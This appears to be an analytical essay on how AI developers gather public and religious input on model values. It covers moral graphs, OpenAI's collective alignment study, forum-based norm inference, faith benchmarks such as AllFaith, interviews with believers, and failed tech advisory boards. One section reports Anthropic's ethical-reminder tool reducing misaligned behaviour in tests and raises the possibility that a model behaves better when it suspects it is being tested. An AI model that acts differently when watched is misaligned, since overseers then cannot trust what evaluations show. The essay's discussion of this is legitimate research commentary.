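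GPT-4 also wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another in a particular situation. Each participant read three of these stories and judged whether the character had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The finished graph had 100 arrows.

Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages, to find the best value for each situation. A value scores highly when arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values. Suppose many participants think A is wiser than B, and only a few compare A with D, but those few prefer D. A gets more direct votes, but D can rank first under PageRank because A's high score adds to D's. They compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and then following the referrals.

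They hoped that this would give experience more weight than numbers. As a test, they looked for conversations with women who said they had had or considered an abortion, and found 60. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more participants' judgements came in, but slipped slightly on a count of direct votes. This evidence is encouraging but slight, because it concerns one value that appeared in about 13 conversations. The result also depends on who counts as an expert, and this test would not have counted a priest who had counselled pregnant women for thirty years.

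Among participants, 89% thought their value was placed fairly in the graph, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. The researchers also ran two Polis votes with similar samples, and the moral graph scored better on every relevant question about legitimacy. But people may well prefer a 15-minute conversation with an attentive chatbot to a screen of statements, regardless of what the developer does with their answers.

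Participants endorsed 38.2% of the cards written for their own question and 38.3% of those written for the other questions. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values apply to new situations. It could also mean that the cards are so general that they fit abortion and unfinished homework equally well. The researchers had found much the same fault in the public's constitution.

The interview can also misrepresent believers who value obedience itself. In a table of examples, the researchers class "Follow the word of the religious leader" as a rule. Next to it, they show what they would record as a value instead, in words that participants had arrived at. One example is helping the girl find people in her life with more wisdom and experience, which could mean a grandmother as well as a priest and so doesn't require a religious leader.

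The stories can also skew the results. The researchers designed them to make each change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants judged a case GPT-4 had already argued for one side. The researchers acknowledge that a model's biases could sway people this way. In about 4% of cases, they found no value that both sides considered wiser than their own, and they left these conflicts out of the graph.

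Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model on their first graph, though they were working on a larger one for that purpose. They demonstrated the first graph by giving GPT-4 suitable cards during a conversation with a member of their team.

### Discussing replies in groups

Both of these experiments recruited individuals, so a Catholic in either sample took part as one American among many. Huang and colleagues decided not to analyse the votes by demographic group, partly to avoid claiming that the results represented anyone. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind instead held a series of discussions about language model outputs with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States. They concluded that such discussions are a valuable way to draw out moral views that people hold but haven't put into words.

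Seeing an actual reply would help people express values they might not think to state. For example, a woman who reads "He's in a better place now" might say that her family would never use such a phrase before the burial. She may never have thought of this as a principle, so she wouldn't have typed it into Polis, and other people would have had no reason to vote for it.

*CALMA* (2025) classes both *STELA* and the public constitution as methods for finding out which values matter to people. Other methods start with a list of values and ask people where they stand on each. A religious community probably needs the first kind, since what it cares about most, such as a family's duties to the dead, may not be on the list.

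*STELA* only elicits views, however, and a developer still has to turn the discussions into something it can train on. Somebody must decide which remarks to keep and whether one woman's objection stands for her group. The study also covers only four groups in one country. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that any approach to alignment relies on narrow targets, and that models may demean, stereotype or omit the perspectives of communities outside those targets. An underrepresented group may also have no institution that can complain about the result.

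### Comparing people's rankings with the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) returned to recruiting individuals. About 1,000 people in 19 countries judged model replies in areas where values differ. About a third lived in the United States, leaving an average of about 37 people in each of the other countries. Participants could explain their choices in their own language but had to be able to read English, so the study would have missed many of the world's imams and village priests.

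The participants looked at between five and twenty messages that OpenAI had selected, each with four possible replies. OpenAI had generated three of the replies to reflect different opinions and taken the fourth from GPT-4o. Participants ranked the replies, gave their reasons and wrote their own scoring criteria, without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI then had a reasoning model, the "Model Spec Ranker", rank the same replies according to the Spec.

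On average, people agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. If this figure counts pairs of replies, as seems likely, they agreed on about five of the six pairs in each set of four replies, compared with about three for a random order. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. It was lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

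The ranker is a weak point in this comparison. OpenAI had already trained it on human preference data, and acknowledges that this probably influences how the ranker interprets the Spec. Some of the 80% may therefore reflect what the ranker had learned about people's preferences rather than the Spec itself. A sentence such as "be objective" also allows several rankings, and another model might produce a different one.

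OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted amendments and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want the assistant to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. This may be the study's most practical finding for anyone answering the bereaved. OpenAI points out that the researcher-led method won't work well with many more participants.

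OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short news item, the company updated its guidelines on political content. Reviewers also considered risks that participants couldn't have judged, such as whether a permissive rule could allow mass manipulation. OpenAI said that proposals to change higher levels of the Spec's hierarchy were less likely to succeed, especially at the platform level, whose rules neither operators nor users can override. In Arnstein's terms this is consultation, though OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of how it handled the advice.

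OpenAI concentrated on preferences that were common across the whole group, so minority views had little chance of shaping its proposals. It also didn't show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in them. If a Kenyan Pentecostal ranked a reply low because it treated prayer as a relaxation technique, for example, a researcher might have misread this as a complaint about tone.

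The study ends with changes to a document and doesn't compare how models behaved before and after them. Huang and colleagues could make that kind of comparison with their two constitutions, but their model was a research exercise, while the Model Spec guides the training of products in daily use. In its 2026 account of how it writes the Spec, OpenAI said it was still investing in collective alignment.

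### Inferring a community's norms from its forum

Other researchers have tried to learn what a community accepts without asking its members. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) starts from the observation that members of an online forum show their norms by what they reply to, upvote and leave up. Posts that break the norms tend to be ignored or deleted.

Their method first turns every accepted reply into a long list of numbers, so that replies with similar content and tone lie close together, like towns on a map. When a new message arrives, the method finds the most similar earlier messages and looks at which replies the forum accepted then. It gives each candidate reply a score that depends on how many of those accepted replies lie near it:

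log p(x | h, c) ∝ log [ (1/k) Σ K(x, xⱼ) ]

Here x is the candidate reply, h is the new message and c is the community. The xⱼ are accepted replies to the k messages most similar to h, and K is close to 1 when two replies are alike and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. The researchers then train a model to prefer high-scoring replies to low-scoring ones, much as they would if forum members had ranked the replies.

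On a bereavement forum, for example, most people might tell the mourner they are sorry and ask about his father. A reply like that would have many neighbours and score well, while a paragraph about the evidence for an afterlife would have few and score poorly, even if it were accurate.

Gerard and Volkova tested the idea on five sections of Reddit, including ones for legal advice and history, where members' votes show which replies they preferred. They report that these preferences can be predicted by measuring how densely accepted replies cluster around a given reply, and that comparing a reply only with replies to similar messages works better than using the whole forum. They then applied the method to support groups for people with eating disorders and to Russian-language forums that document conflict. Human annotators, experts and other models preferred the resulting replies to those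 of models trained or prompted in more usual ways.

This could help communities that have no money or staff for rating thousands of replies, or whose members shouldn't have to explain painful experiences to strangers. But the paper warns that acceptance isn't consent or endorsement. Moderators have more influence than members over what stays up, and people who never post have none. A forum may also tolerate things that hurt its members. If people in an eating disorder group are used to exchanging tips on fasting, the method would learn that such tips belong there.

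Religious communities have a further reason for caution, because the formula favours whatever people say most often, while many traditions give more weight to particular people. A learned rabbi's careful ruling would count as one point on the map and score lower than fifty hasty comments that resemble each other. A researcher can also collect a community's posts without inviting anyone, so the community has no natural occasion to object. In a way, the method is closer to pretraining, which also uses people's writing without their participation.

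### A reminder in the middle of a task

Anthropic got the idea for its reminder tool from a session in which scholars of neuroscience and character formation repeatedly discussed how other people contribute to moral growth. For instance, a mentor can act as an outside conscience when someone is pressured to act against their values.

To test whether a model could use something similar, Anthropic gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use the tool just before actions with serious consequences, and often mentioned its own conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision-making process, they saw "markedly lower" rates of misaligned behaviour on several internal tests.

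The announcement doesn't include rates, so readers can't tell how much misconduct fell. It also leaves out the names of the tests and the model, the wording of the reminder, and how many times the researchers ran the experiment. In May 2026 Anthropic said it planned to share more results soon.

The company admits it doesn't yet know how much of the effect comes from the reminder and how much from stopping to reflect. Separating the two would require at least two more versions of the experiment. In one, the tool would return a neutral sentence, such as "Continue when you are ready", so Claude would pause without reading any moral content. In the other, Claude would get the full reminder at the start of the task and no pause later. It would also help to check whether the reminder makes Claude suspect it is being tested, since a model might behave better for that reason alone.

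Claude's tool captures only part of the scholars' idea. They had talked about the influence of other people, such as a mentor who knows you, may disagree with you and can notice what you have left out. The tool involves no other person and repeats commitments that Anthropic had already given the model, so the scholars contributed a technique but did not change the values. They also took part as experts, not as representatives of a community.

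The result of this comparison matters to religious communities because they could write their own versions of the reminder if its wording makes the difference. Anthropic could then test a rabbi's wording against a humanist's on the same tasks. If the effect comes entirely from the pause, the wording hardly matters and communities would have little reason to write their own.

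## Surveys, interviews and tests made with religious communities

A religious group can put its own questions to a model and publish the results without waiting for the developer to consult it. Four American universities did this in May 2026 as the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI). The members are Brigham Young (Latter-day Saint), Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish), according to the Jesuit magazine America (2026).

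The AllFaith benchmark is a set of 150 questions with a marking scheme. Other researchers have asked believers directly what they want from AI, and heard complaints that the benchmark would not have revealed.

### Counting mentions of religion

Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, tested models for "omissive bias", their term for regularly leaving out a relevant perspective. They had noticed that models often told troubled users to talk to a friend, teacher or coach, but rarely to a priest or an imam. Most tests for bias look instead for something objectionable in an answer, such as a stereotype.

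The researchers began with about 838,000 real conversations between ChatGPT and users who had agreed to share them. Software pulled out some 1.2 million possible questions, two language models cut these to about 1,100, and the researchers picked 205 by hand. Contributors from faith communities and the universities supplied another 138. The questions don't ask about religion, but religion might be relevant to the answer, as in "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?"

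The researchers then surveyed 1,125 American adults. Each person rated ten questions from 1 to 5 on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders. The benchmark kept the 150 questions on which people's expectations and the models' answers differed most.

| Source of questions | Candidates | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversations | 205 | 109 |
| Latter-day Saint materials | 60 | 26 |
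| Jewish contributors | 28 | 5 |
| Notre Dame researchers | 26 | 3 |
| Baylor researchers | 24 | 7 |
| **Total** | **343** | **150** |

Each of 27 models answered every question once, with no standing instructions. One of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored all the answers, including its own, from 0 to 4. The researchers gave full credit for any score above zero, so an answer that mentioned prayer in passing counted as much as one that discussed theology at length.

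The average score was 0.084, which means that about one answer in twelve mentioned religion. Most models scored close to 0.1. The exception was xAI's Grok 4.20, which the researchers think may mention religion more because its training data includes posts from the social network X. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* gives figures for three themes:

| Theme | How often people expected religion | How often models mentioned it |
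|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics | 45% | 5% |

### How far to trust the score

Wingate and colleagues conclude that models bring up religion for abstract questions, such as the meaning of life, but seldom for practical troubles like grief. Their own results don't clearly support this. Grief has the highest of the rates that Axios reports, and the paper's results section also lists it among the themes where models mentioned religion more. A later section lists it among the lowest, but that section uses different category names and may sort the questions differently. The grief theme also has only ten questions, so one question that every model answered by mentioning prayer would raise the rate by ten points.

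The choice of questions is a bigger problem. If a teacher set 343 questions and reported the average mark on only the 150 the class did worst on, the class would look weaker than it was. Each question also had only about 33 ratings, so if 55% of Americans would really expect religion in an answer, the survey's figure could easily be off by nine points. Picking the widest gaps favours questions where this error made the gap look wider. The consortium could avoid this by using half of the ratings to choose the questions and the other half to measure the gap.

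But selection doesn't explain the whole gap. Across all 343 candidate questions, people's average rating was about 3, or "maybe", while models generally left religion out. The correlation between the two was 0.257, so people's expectations account for only about 7% of the variation in what models did. The candidates weren't a neutral sample either, because the researchers had told the filtering models to keep only questions where a strong answer would probably be incomplete without religion or something like it.

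Another limitation is that the survey asked people what they would expect in an answer when two ordinary people are talking, not what they want from a chatbot. Someone might expect a neighbour to mention church and still prefer that a chatbot didn't. The instructions listed "moral laws" as a religious idea, so an atheist who expected an answer about lying to mention moral rules could reasonably have ticked "probably yes". And the percentages depend on whether a "maybe" counts as expecting religion.

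One sample question is "How old is the universe?" GPT-5.4 answered that it is about 13.8 billion years old and scored zero. The researchers fault the answer for leaving out creation narratives, including young-earth ones, but many believers would think it was a good answer.

Another sample answer casts doubt on the judge. GPT-5.4 advised a user who regretted a year of mistakes to consider talking to a "therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". The marking scheme gives credit for including a religious leader in a list of options, but this answer appears as an example of an answer with no religion in it. Gemini may not have classified a spiritual advisor as a religious leader. Wingate and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's reliability needs more testing.

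The name "AllFaith" also suggests wider coverage than the consortium has so far. Of the 41 benchmark questions that didn't come from ChatGPT users, 26 came from Latter-day Saint materials, and the rest came from Protestant, Jewish and Catholic contributors. Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists may have been among the survey's respondents, but none of their institutions wrote questions. The consortium knows this, and CEFE-AI (2026) asked other traditions for help in a June presentation.

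Wingate and colleagues also read Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec and found almost no mentions of religion in either. They infer that nobody decided to leave religion out of the answers, and that the omission may come from training that favours secular, therapeutic or procedural advice. This is plausible but untested. A specification can also cover religion without naming it, for instance by telling the model to work within a framework the user has made clear. But the mourner whose father died on Tuesday has not stated one, so communities could ask for a written policy on when a model should raise religion first. The researchers suggest that a model might mention religious support as one possibility, or ask whether the user would like advice from a religious perspective.

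### Advice on changing religion

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) reports another of the consortium's tests, on how models respond to people who are thinking of converting. A simulated user told 20 models that he had belonged to one religion all his life, felt drawn to another and wanted their thoughts. Each model replied once for each of the 182 ordered pairs of 14 options, which included atheism and agnosticism, for a total of 3,640 replies. GPT 5.4 rated each reply from 1 (strong discouragement) to 7 (strong encouragement). To check these ratings, six people rated 28 of the replies, and GPT 5.4 came within a point of their consensus 88% of the time.

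The main measure compares how a model treats joining and leaving each religion:

Asymmetry = (1/R) Σ |Jᵣ − Lᵣ|

Here R is the number of religions, Jᵣ is the average rating of replies to people who want to join religion r, and Lᵣ is the average for people who want to leave it. A model that encouraged or discouraged everybody equally would score zero.

No model scored zero. On average, the models favoured Catholicism, the Baha'i faith and Sikhism, and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. The odds that a model would encourage someone to join were 67% lower for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholicism. Grok 4.20 had the largest asymmetry. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversion in general, while the other models tended to go along with the user. Buddhism's average was almost even because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it, while four other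 models strongly disfavoured it.

A model may appear to favour one religion partly because it disfavours another. Every reply is about leaving one religion and joining another, so the differences between J and L must add up to zero across the 14. Suppose a model gave a neutral 4 to every conversion except those involving Jehovah's Witnesses, with a 6 for leaving them and a 2 for joining them. It would then appear to favour all 13 other options by about 0.3 points, although it had no preference among them.

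Israelsen and colleagues decline to call the asymmetries religious bias, because religions differ in how open they are to converts and how much they demand. The consortium's publicity was less careful, and Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) describes "clear and consistent biases". When a Jewish user felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned that former members report high psychological costs of leaving. A Witness might call this warning prejudice, while someone who has left might think it the most useful thing the model could have said. The test can show that the model treats the two directions of conversion differently, but it can't show which of these people is right.

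### What 15 Hindus noticed

For *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026), Das, Kundu and colleagues interviewed 15 practising Hindus in Bangladesh for about 40 minutes each. Most of the AI answers that bothered the interviewees mentioned religion, so those answers would have received full credit under AllFaith's marking scheme.

One man asked an AI system about caste and got what he called a textbook answer, that caste is based on people's qualities and duties. In his experience, caste in Bangladesh doesn't work like that. When he asked for pictures of different castes, the system drew a man in a kind of turban he had never seen a Brahmin wear there. A woman asked ChatGPT about Ramthakur, a Bengali saint, and got an answer about the god Rama.

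Another man thought the systems leaned towards stories about gods with human forms and neglected Advaita, a philosophical school that teaches that the self and ultimate reality are one. He objected that somebody who saw only these answers would take them for the whole of Hinduism, though he didn't object to the stories themselves. His complaint is a specific example of the general worry that AI homogenises traditions.

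Participants objected most strongly to systems that speak as gods. One had seen videos in which Krishna gives advice about teenage love that isn't in the Bhagavad Gita, the scripture in which Krishna teaches the warrior Arjuna. He and his friends used to laugh at fake quotations like these, but now that a realistic Krishna speaks the words, laughing feels to him like mocking the god. Others described videos in which the goddess Lakshmi threatens years of bad luck to anyone who doesn't share them. A man who had tried a Gita chatbot found its answers confident but generic. He pointed out that Krishna knew Arjuna deeply, while the chatbot had no information about his own struggles.

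The participants also found AI useful. A woman who knew little about the scriptures asked it for verses that applied to stress at the office. One man said caste rules forbade him to touch certain scriptures because he isn't a Brahmin, so he used AI as a "loophole" to learn what was in them.

Based on their interviews, Das and colleagues recommend that a system say which tradition an interpretation comes from, tell the user when Hindus disagree, and avoid speaking in the first person as a deity. Developers could turn these recommendations into rules, and the last would be a clear one for companies that build scripture chatbots. But the researchers recruited partly through their own networks and don't claim that their findings apply to Hindus generally. Hindus elsewhere might, for example, welcome a chatbot that speaks as Krishna.

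### AI and prayer

Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, studied prayer rather than religious teaching. They advertised in Korean and English to several religious communities at a university, but only Christians took part. They first asked eight Korean Christians in their twenties to keep a diary of their prayers for two weeks. The participants valued reflecting on themselves, becoming calm, feeling part of a community and, above all, a genuine connection with God.

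The researchers then designed four imaginary services and showed them to 21 Korean Christians, including five from the first group. One service, Daily Thankful, would search a user's messages and photographs for things to thank God for. Another would ask questions about a prayer the user had written. A third would bring up the user's old prayers at seemingly random moments, and the fourth would show similar prayers by other people.

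Fourteen of the 21 said they would use Daily Thankful, more than for any other service, but it also drew some of the most serious criticism. One participant said that a prayer of thanks is meant for looking back on the day quietly and alone, so having AI review the day felt uncomfortable. A developer that counted only the willing users would have built the service without learning of this objection.

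A man in the diary study had tried having ChatGPT write his prayers. He disliked it because it left him no room to think, and preferred a Bible app that asked him questions. Other participants didn't want any AI between themselves and God. Kwon and colleagues argue that designers should treat not using AI as a legitimate choice. It is hard for a benchmark like AllFaith to account for that choice, because a response that doesn't mention prayer gets no credit, even if the user wanted the model to stay out of it.

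### What surveys, interviews and tests can tell a developer

A survey can show how common a view is if it asks the right people the right question. The AllFaith survey found, for example, that more religious people expected more references to religion, though even non-religious people thought religion moderately relevant. But ratings alone can't show why people chose them. Interviews can provide those reasons and reveal problems that the researchers hadn't thought of, such as the confusion of Ramthakur with Rama, but interviews with 15 people can't show how many others share a complaint. Only tests examine the model itself, and a developer can repeat them on each new version, but they measure only what their designers chose to count.

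Interviews, tests and surveys could work well in sequence. Researchers could turn the Ramthakur mistake into a test of whether models recognise two hundred regional saints. A survey of Bengali Hindus could then show which mistakes matter most to them, and whether most of them share the objection to chatbots that speak as Krishna.

These studies suggest that religious leaders and ordinary members may want different things from AI, but none compared the two groups' answers to the same questions, so they can't confirm it. John Paul Kimes, a priest at Notre Dame, and Daniel Feldman, a rabbi at Yeshiva, took part in the AllFaith work, which rewards a model for referring people to clergy. Some of the Korean Christians liked the idea of AI because they could tell it things they found hard to tell other people. The Hindu who used AI as a loophole valued it for getting him around a religious rule.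 If a developer asked only the people who uphold that rule, they might well tell it to close the loophole.

Not all members want to avoid their authorities, though. One of the other Hindus worried that instant answers would stop people from consulting scholars and comparing books. A developer could explore these differences fairly cheaply by showing the same ten replies to fifty clergy and five hundred members of their congregations, and asking both groups which one they would want a grieving relative to receive.

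Research with other communities would probably change the questions as well as the answers. The conversion test covers joining and leaving Islam, Buddhism and atheism, but the researchers who wrote it came only from Brigham Young University and a foundation that supports the consortium. Humanists might write a test that counts how often a model brings up God after a user has said he doesn't believe. Israelsen and colleagues name tribal and folk traditions as a gap in their own work. Indigenous communities that restrict some knowledge to certain people might think a model should decline to describe a ceremony when asked about it.

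### Pressing a developer without an invitation

A public test gives a community some control over the agenda, whereas at a company's meeting the staff explain the models and choose the topics. The CEFE-AI consortium chose its own questions, ran them on commercial models and named the companies. It collected its data between 5 and 19 May and announced the results on 26 May, at a conference in Athens where a Latter-day Saint apostle gave the keynote. Axios covered the results, and within a week an article for FaithInvest reported them to another religious audience. CEFE-AI also plans a leaderboard, which would let a company see when its rivals were doing better.

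Publicity can distort results. BYU announced that "all major AI models ignore faith", although the models mentioned faith in about a twelfth of their answers, and the questions were chosen partly because models didn't mention it when answering them. Baylor University reported that most people expect religious perspectives in answers to ethics questions, but Axios gives a figure of 45% for that theme. Weldon wrote in *Are AI models biased against religion?*, for FaithInvest, that models avoided religion even when users indicated they might find it appropriate. But the survey's respondents had indicated this, and the models never saw their ratings. A developer could use these exaggerations as grounds for dismissing the test.

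Older tests show that outsiders can draw attention to a problem without solving it. In 2021 researchers found that GPT-3 produced violent completions for 66% of prompts about Muslims, compared with 5% to 15% for other religions. According to Israelsen and colleagues, many general tests of bias now cover religion partly because of such findings. But *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) cites research from as late as 2025 in which models still disproportionately linked Islam with violence and terrorism.

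A test that counts only stereotypes can also push models towards the different fault of refusing to discuss a religious group, because a refusal contains no stereotypes. *Divine LLaMAs* (2024) examined how models attribute emotions to people of different religions, and found that one version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 56% of the time for Jews and 32% for Muslims, but almost never for the non-religious.

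AllFaith has the opposite weakness, because it counts only mentions of religion. CEFE-AI's presentation shows an answer about happiness that scored 5.0, the highest mark among its examples, on the grounds that it "includes a reference to Buddhism". That reference takes up a few words of a long answer that also cites psychologists, Aristotle and the Stoics. A developer could get close to the maximum score by instructing its model to end every answer with "You could also talk to a priest, rabbi or imam." Telling the mourner that God had taken his father as a punishment would also earn full credit. Wingate and colleagues acknowledge that they measure whether religion appears, not whether the model handles it well, and they want future tests to cover accuracy, respect and usefulness.

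The consortium could make some improvements without a new benchmark. Gemini's five-point scale already distinguished passing mentions of religion from meaningful ones, so the consortium could report the two separately. It could also ask each question three times: once as it stands, once from a user who mentions his mosque and once from a user who says that prayer never did anything for him. A model would do well only if it brought up religion with the user who mentions his mosque and left it out with the one who dismisses prayer, so automatically adding a sentence about clergy wouldn't work. People would still need to judge the answers to the original question, where the user gives no sign either way, and the Hindu and Korean interviews suggest that these judges should include ordinary believers as well as clergy.

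## How outside advisory bodies to technology companies have broken down

A company's advisory committee has less freedom than the universities behind the AllFaith benchmark, which can publish scores whether or not AI companies like them. The company usually picks the committee's members, calls its meetings and can end the arrangement. The dialogues between AI developers and religious groups are too recent to show whether such arrangements last. But technology companies have used outside advisers for years, and some of these relationships ended publicly, with letters and announcements that help explain what went wrong. None of these advisory bodies was religious, but their members lent companies their time and reputations in the hope of changing decisions, as clergy who meet with AI developers do now.

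### A dispute over one member

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) wrote that the council would consider hard questions under the company's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The eight members included a philosopher, a former diplomat and a privacy researcher. They were to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions.

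One of the eight was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Within days, nearly 2,500 Google employees and more than 300 outsiders had signed a petition to remove her, according to Common Dreams' *Worker Power Wins* (2019). They objected to her positions on immigrants and on gay and transgender people. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s AI council faces blowback over a conservative member* describes a smaller dispute over Dyan Gibbens, whose company developed autonomous systems for the defence industry. The privacy researcher, Alessandro Acquisti, turned down his seat. Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. The council had never met, according to AIwire's *Ethical Dispute Ends Google’s AI Ethics Panel* (2019).

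Walker had introduced the members by their careers and said that they would speak for themselves, not for their institutions. That left James's role unclear. Google had a reason to invite her or someone with similar views if it wanted to hear from American conservatives, who also use its products, but the case for her was weaker if it wanted expertise in AI. The announcement didn't explain why Google had chosen any of the eight, so the company had no stated reason to cite when its employees objected.

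AI developers that consult religious communities could easily have the same dispute. Many churches, mosques and synagogues teach that gay relationships are wrong, and an employee who signed the petition against James could object to a bishop on the same grounds. Anthropic hasn't named the groups it has met, which may have helped it avoid a petition. A developer that names its guests could also publish its reason for inviting each one and decide beforehand what it will do if staff object.

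### A promise to ask first

Axon makes Tasers and is the dominant supplier of police body cameras in the United States. When it set up its AI Ethics Board in 2018, Axon promised two meetings a year and one or two public reports. The first eight members included a sheriff, a police chief, computer scientists and civil liberties experts.

For several years Axon often took the board's advice. It kept facial recognition out of its body cameras and withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media. It also announced its automatic number plate reader a year before the first deployments, and said it was building the board's guidelines into the product.

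In 2021 Axon told its ethics board about a plan to arm drones with Tasers. After more than a year of discussion, the board voted 8 to 4 in May 2022 against even a small pilot, in which police would have used the drone only where it might save them from firing a gun. Later that month a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to be stationed in schools and other public places and linked to surveillance cameras. The board had never considered this use. Its chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup in *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required.

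Four days after the announcement, nine of the 12 members resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine had apparently been willing to let it go ahead. They resigned because Axon had made a much bigger decision without asking them. Advisers have less power with a promise of consultation than with a veto, but they can easily tell when the company has broken that promise.

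The resignations had some effect. Axon paused the drone programme, and more than a year later it had still not shipped an armed drone. But the company could replace its advisers on terms that suited it better. In September 2022 it introduced a new ethics council, led by one of its executive vice presidents, to advise on "a limited number of products per year". The Markup found that Axon's website had no reports from the new council and no longer had the old board's reports. In July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots.

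The board's best-known success didn't last either. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people, according to an Associated Press story in the Sentinel Colorado. Smith said the technology had become much more accurate since 2019. He may be right, and a company needn't keep following advice about an unreliable technology if the technology improves. But the people who had judged it unreliable no longer had access to Axon's tests, and Friedman could only ask through the press that the company publish them.

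### Leaving a partnership that carries on

Amazon, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and other technology firms jointly founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to discuss good practice with outside groups. By October 2020 it had over 100 members, more than half of them non-profit, civic or human rights organisations, according to *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). The digital rights group Access Now resigned that month after about a year as a member.

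In its letter, Access Now said that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the partnership. It had found no sign that membership changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society regularly. Outside groups outnumbered the companies but had little power over what any company did with its own products. Thirty religious delegates meeting with five of a developer's staff would have just as little power over its model if the meeting decided nothing about it.

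Access Now also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. The partnership's members had radically different views, so their joint publications could not take that position. The conflict was foreseeable, because Access Now had written when it joined, in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, that ethical principles were only a first step and that binding safeguards had to accompany them. Other members may have been content with shared guidance. Human Rights Watch was also a member in 2020, so one group's letter can't show that the partnership was useless to all its members.

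Resigning is often the only way an adviser can penalize a company, and here it did the companies very little harm, because they lost one critic and could still point to more than fifty other civil groups. Advisers can lose more by leaving. The nine who resigned from Axon's board gave up their ability to see what the company was considering making and to warn legislators and the public.

### A new owner

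Twitter formed its Trust and Safety Council in 2016 and disbanded it in 2022. Around 100 organisations advised the company on hate speech, child exploitation, suicide and other dangers to users. They included the Samaritans, who run a suicide helpline, and the gay rights group GLAAD, according to Axios' *Twitter disbands Trust and Safety Council* (2022). The members were volunteers and did not rule on individual posts or make decisions for the company.

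Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022. Sixteen former members of the company's Trust and Safety Council describe what followed in *Joint Statement on the Disbanding of the Twitter Trust and Safety Council* (2022), published by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group. Under Musk, Twitter never consulted the full council and repeatedly rescheduled its meetings, although senior staff said they wanted to keep working with it. On 8 December three members resigned, saying that users' safety was declining. Four days later Twitter dissolved the council by email, less than an hour before it was due to meet. Twitter wrote that the council was "not the best structure" for getting outside views.

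The staff who gave those assurances may have meant them, but they no longer controlled the decision. The same could happen at an AI company after a sale, a change of chief executive or a quarrel among founders. Several of Anthropic's religious guests described its staff as sincere, which is a good reason to expect honest meetings this year but a much weaker reason to expect that meetings will still be held in five years.

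The advisers also took the blame for decisions that weren't theirs. After the three resigned, Musk wrote that it was "a crime that they refused to take action on child exploitation for years!" The council had no power to take such action, though one of its groups gave advice on child exploitation. *Musk’s Twitter dissolves its Trust and Safety Council* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2022) reports that the former members became targets of online attacks after his post. A rabbi who had advised a developer on grief could face similar anger if its chatbot told a bereaved user something terrible, even if the developer had ignored her advice. A published record of what she recommended would give her some protection.

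### A body with money and binding powers

Meta's Oversight Board has more protection than any of these bodies. Since 2020 it has heard appeals about posts that Facebook and Instagram removed or left up, and Meta must follow its decisions on those posts. The board also recommends policy changes, which Meta must answer but can reject. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* reports that the board made over 300 recommendations in five years and that Meta implemented 75% of them. That percentage counts a clearer notice to users the same as a change in what they may say, so it is a poor measure of how much the board has changed Meta's conduct.

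The board's binding power also doesn't cover the company's largest decisions. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg began closing Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States and loosening the company's rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. In April the board criticised Meta for acting "hastily", but its power to decide whether a particular post stayed up didn't allow it to restore the programme.

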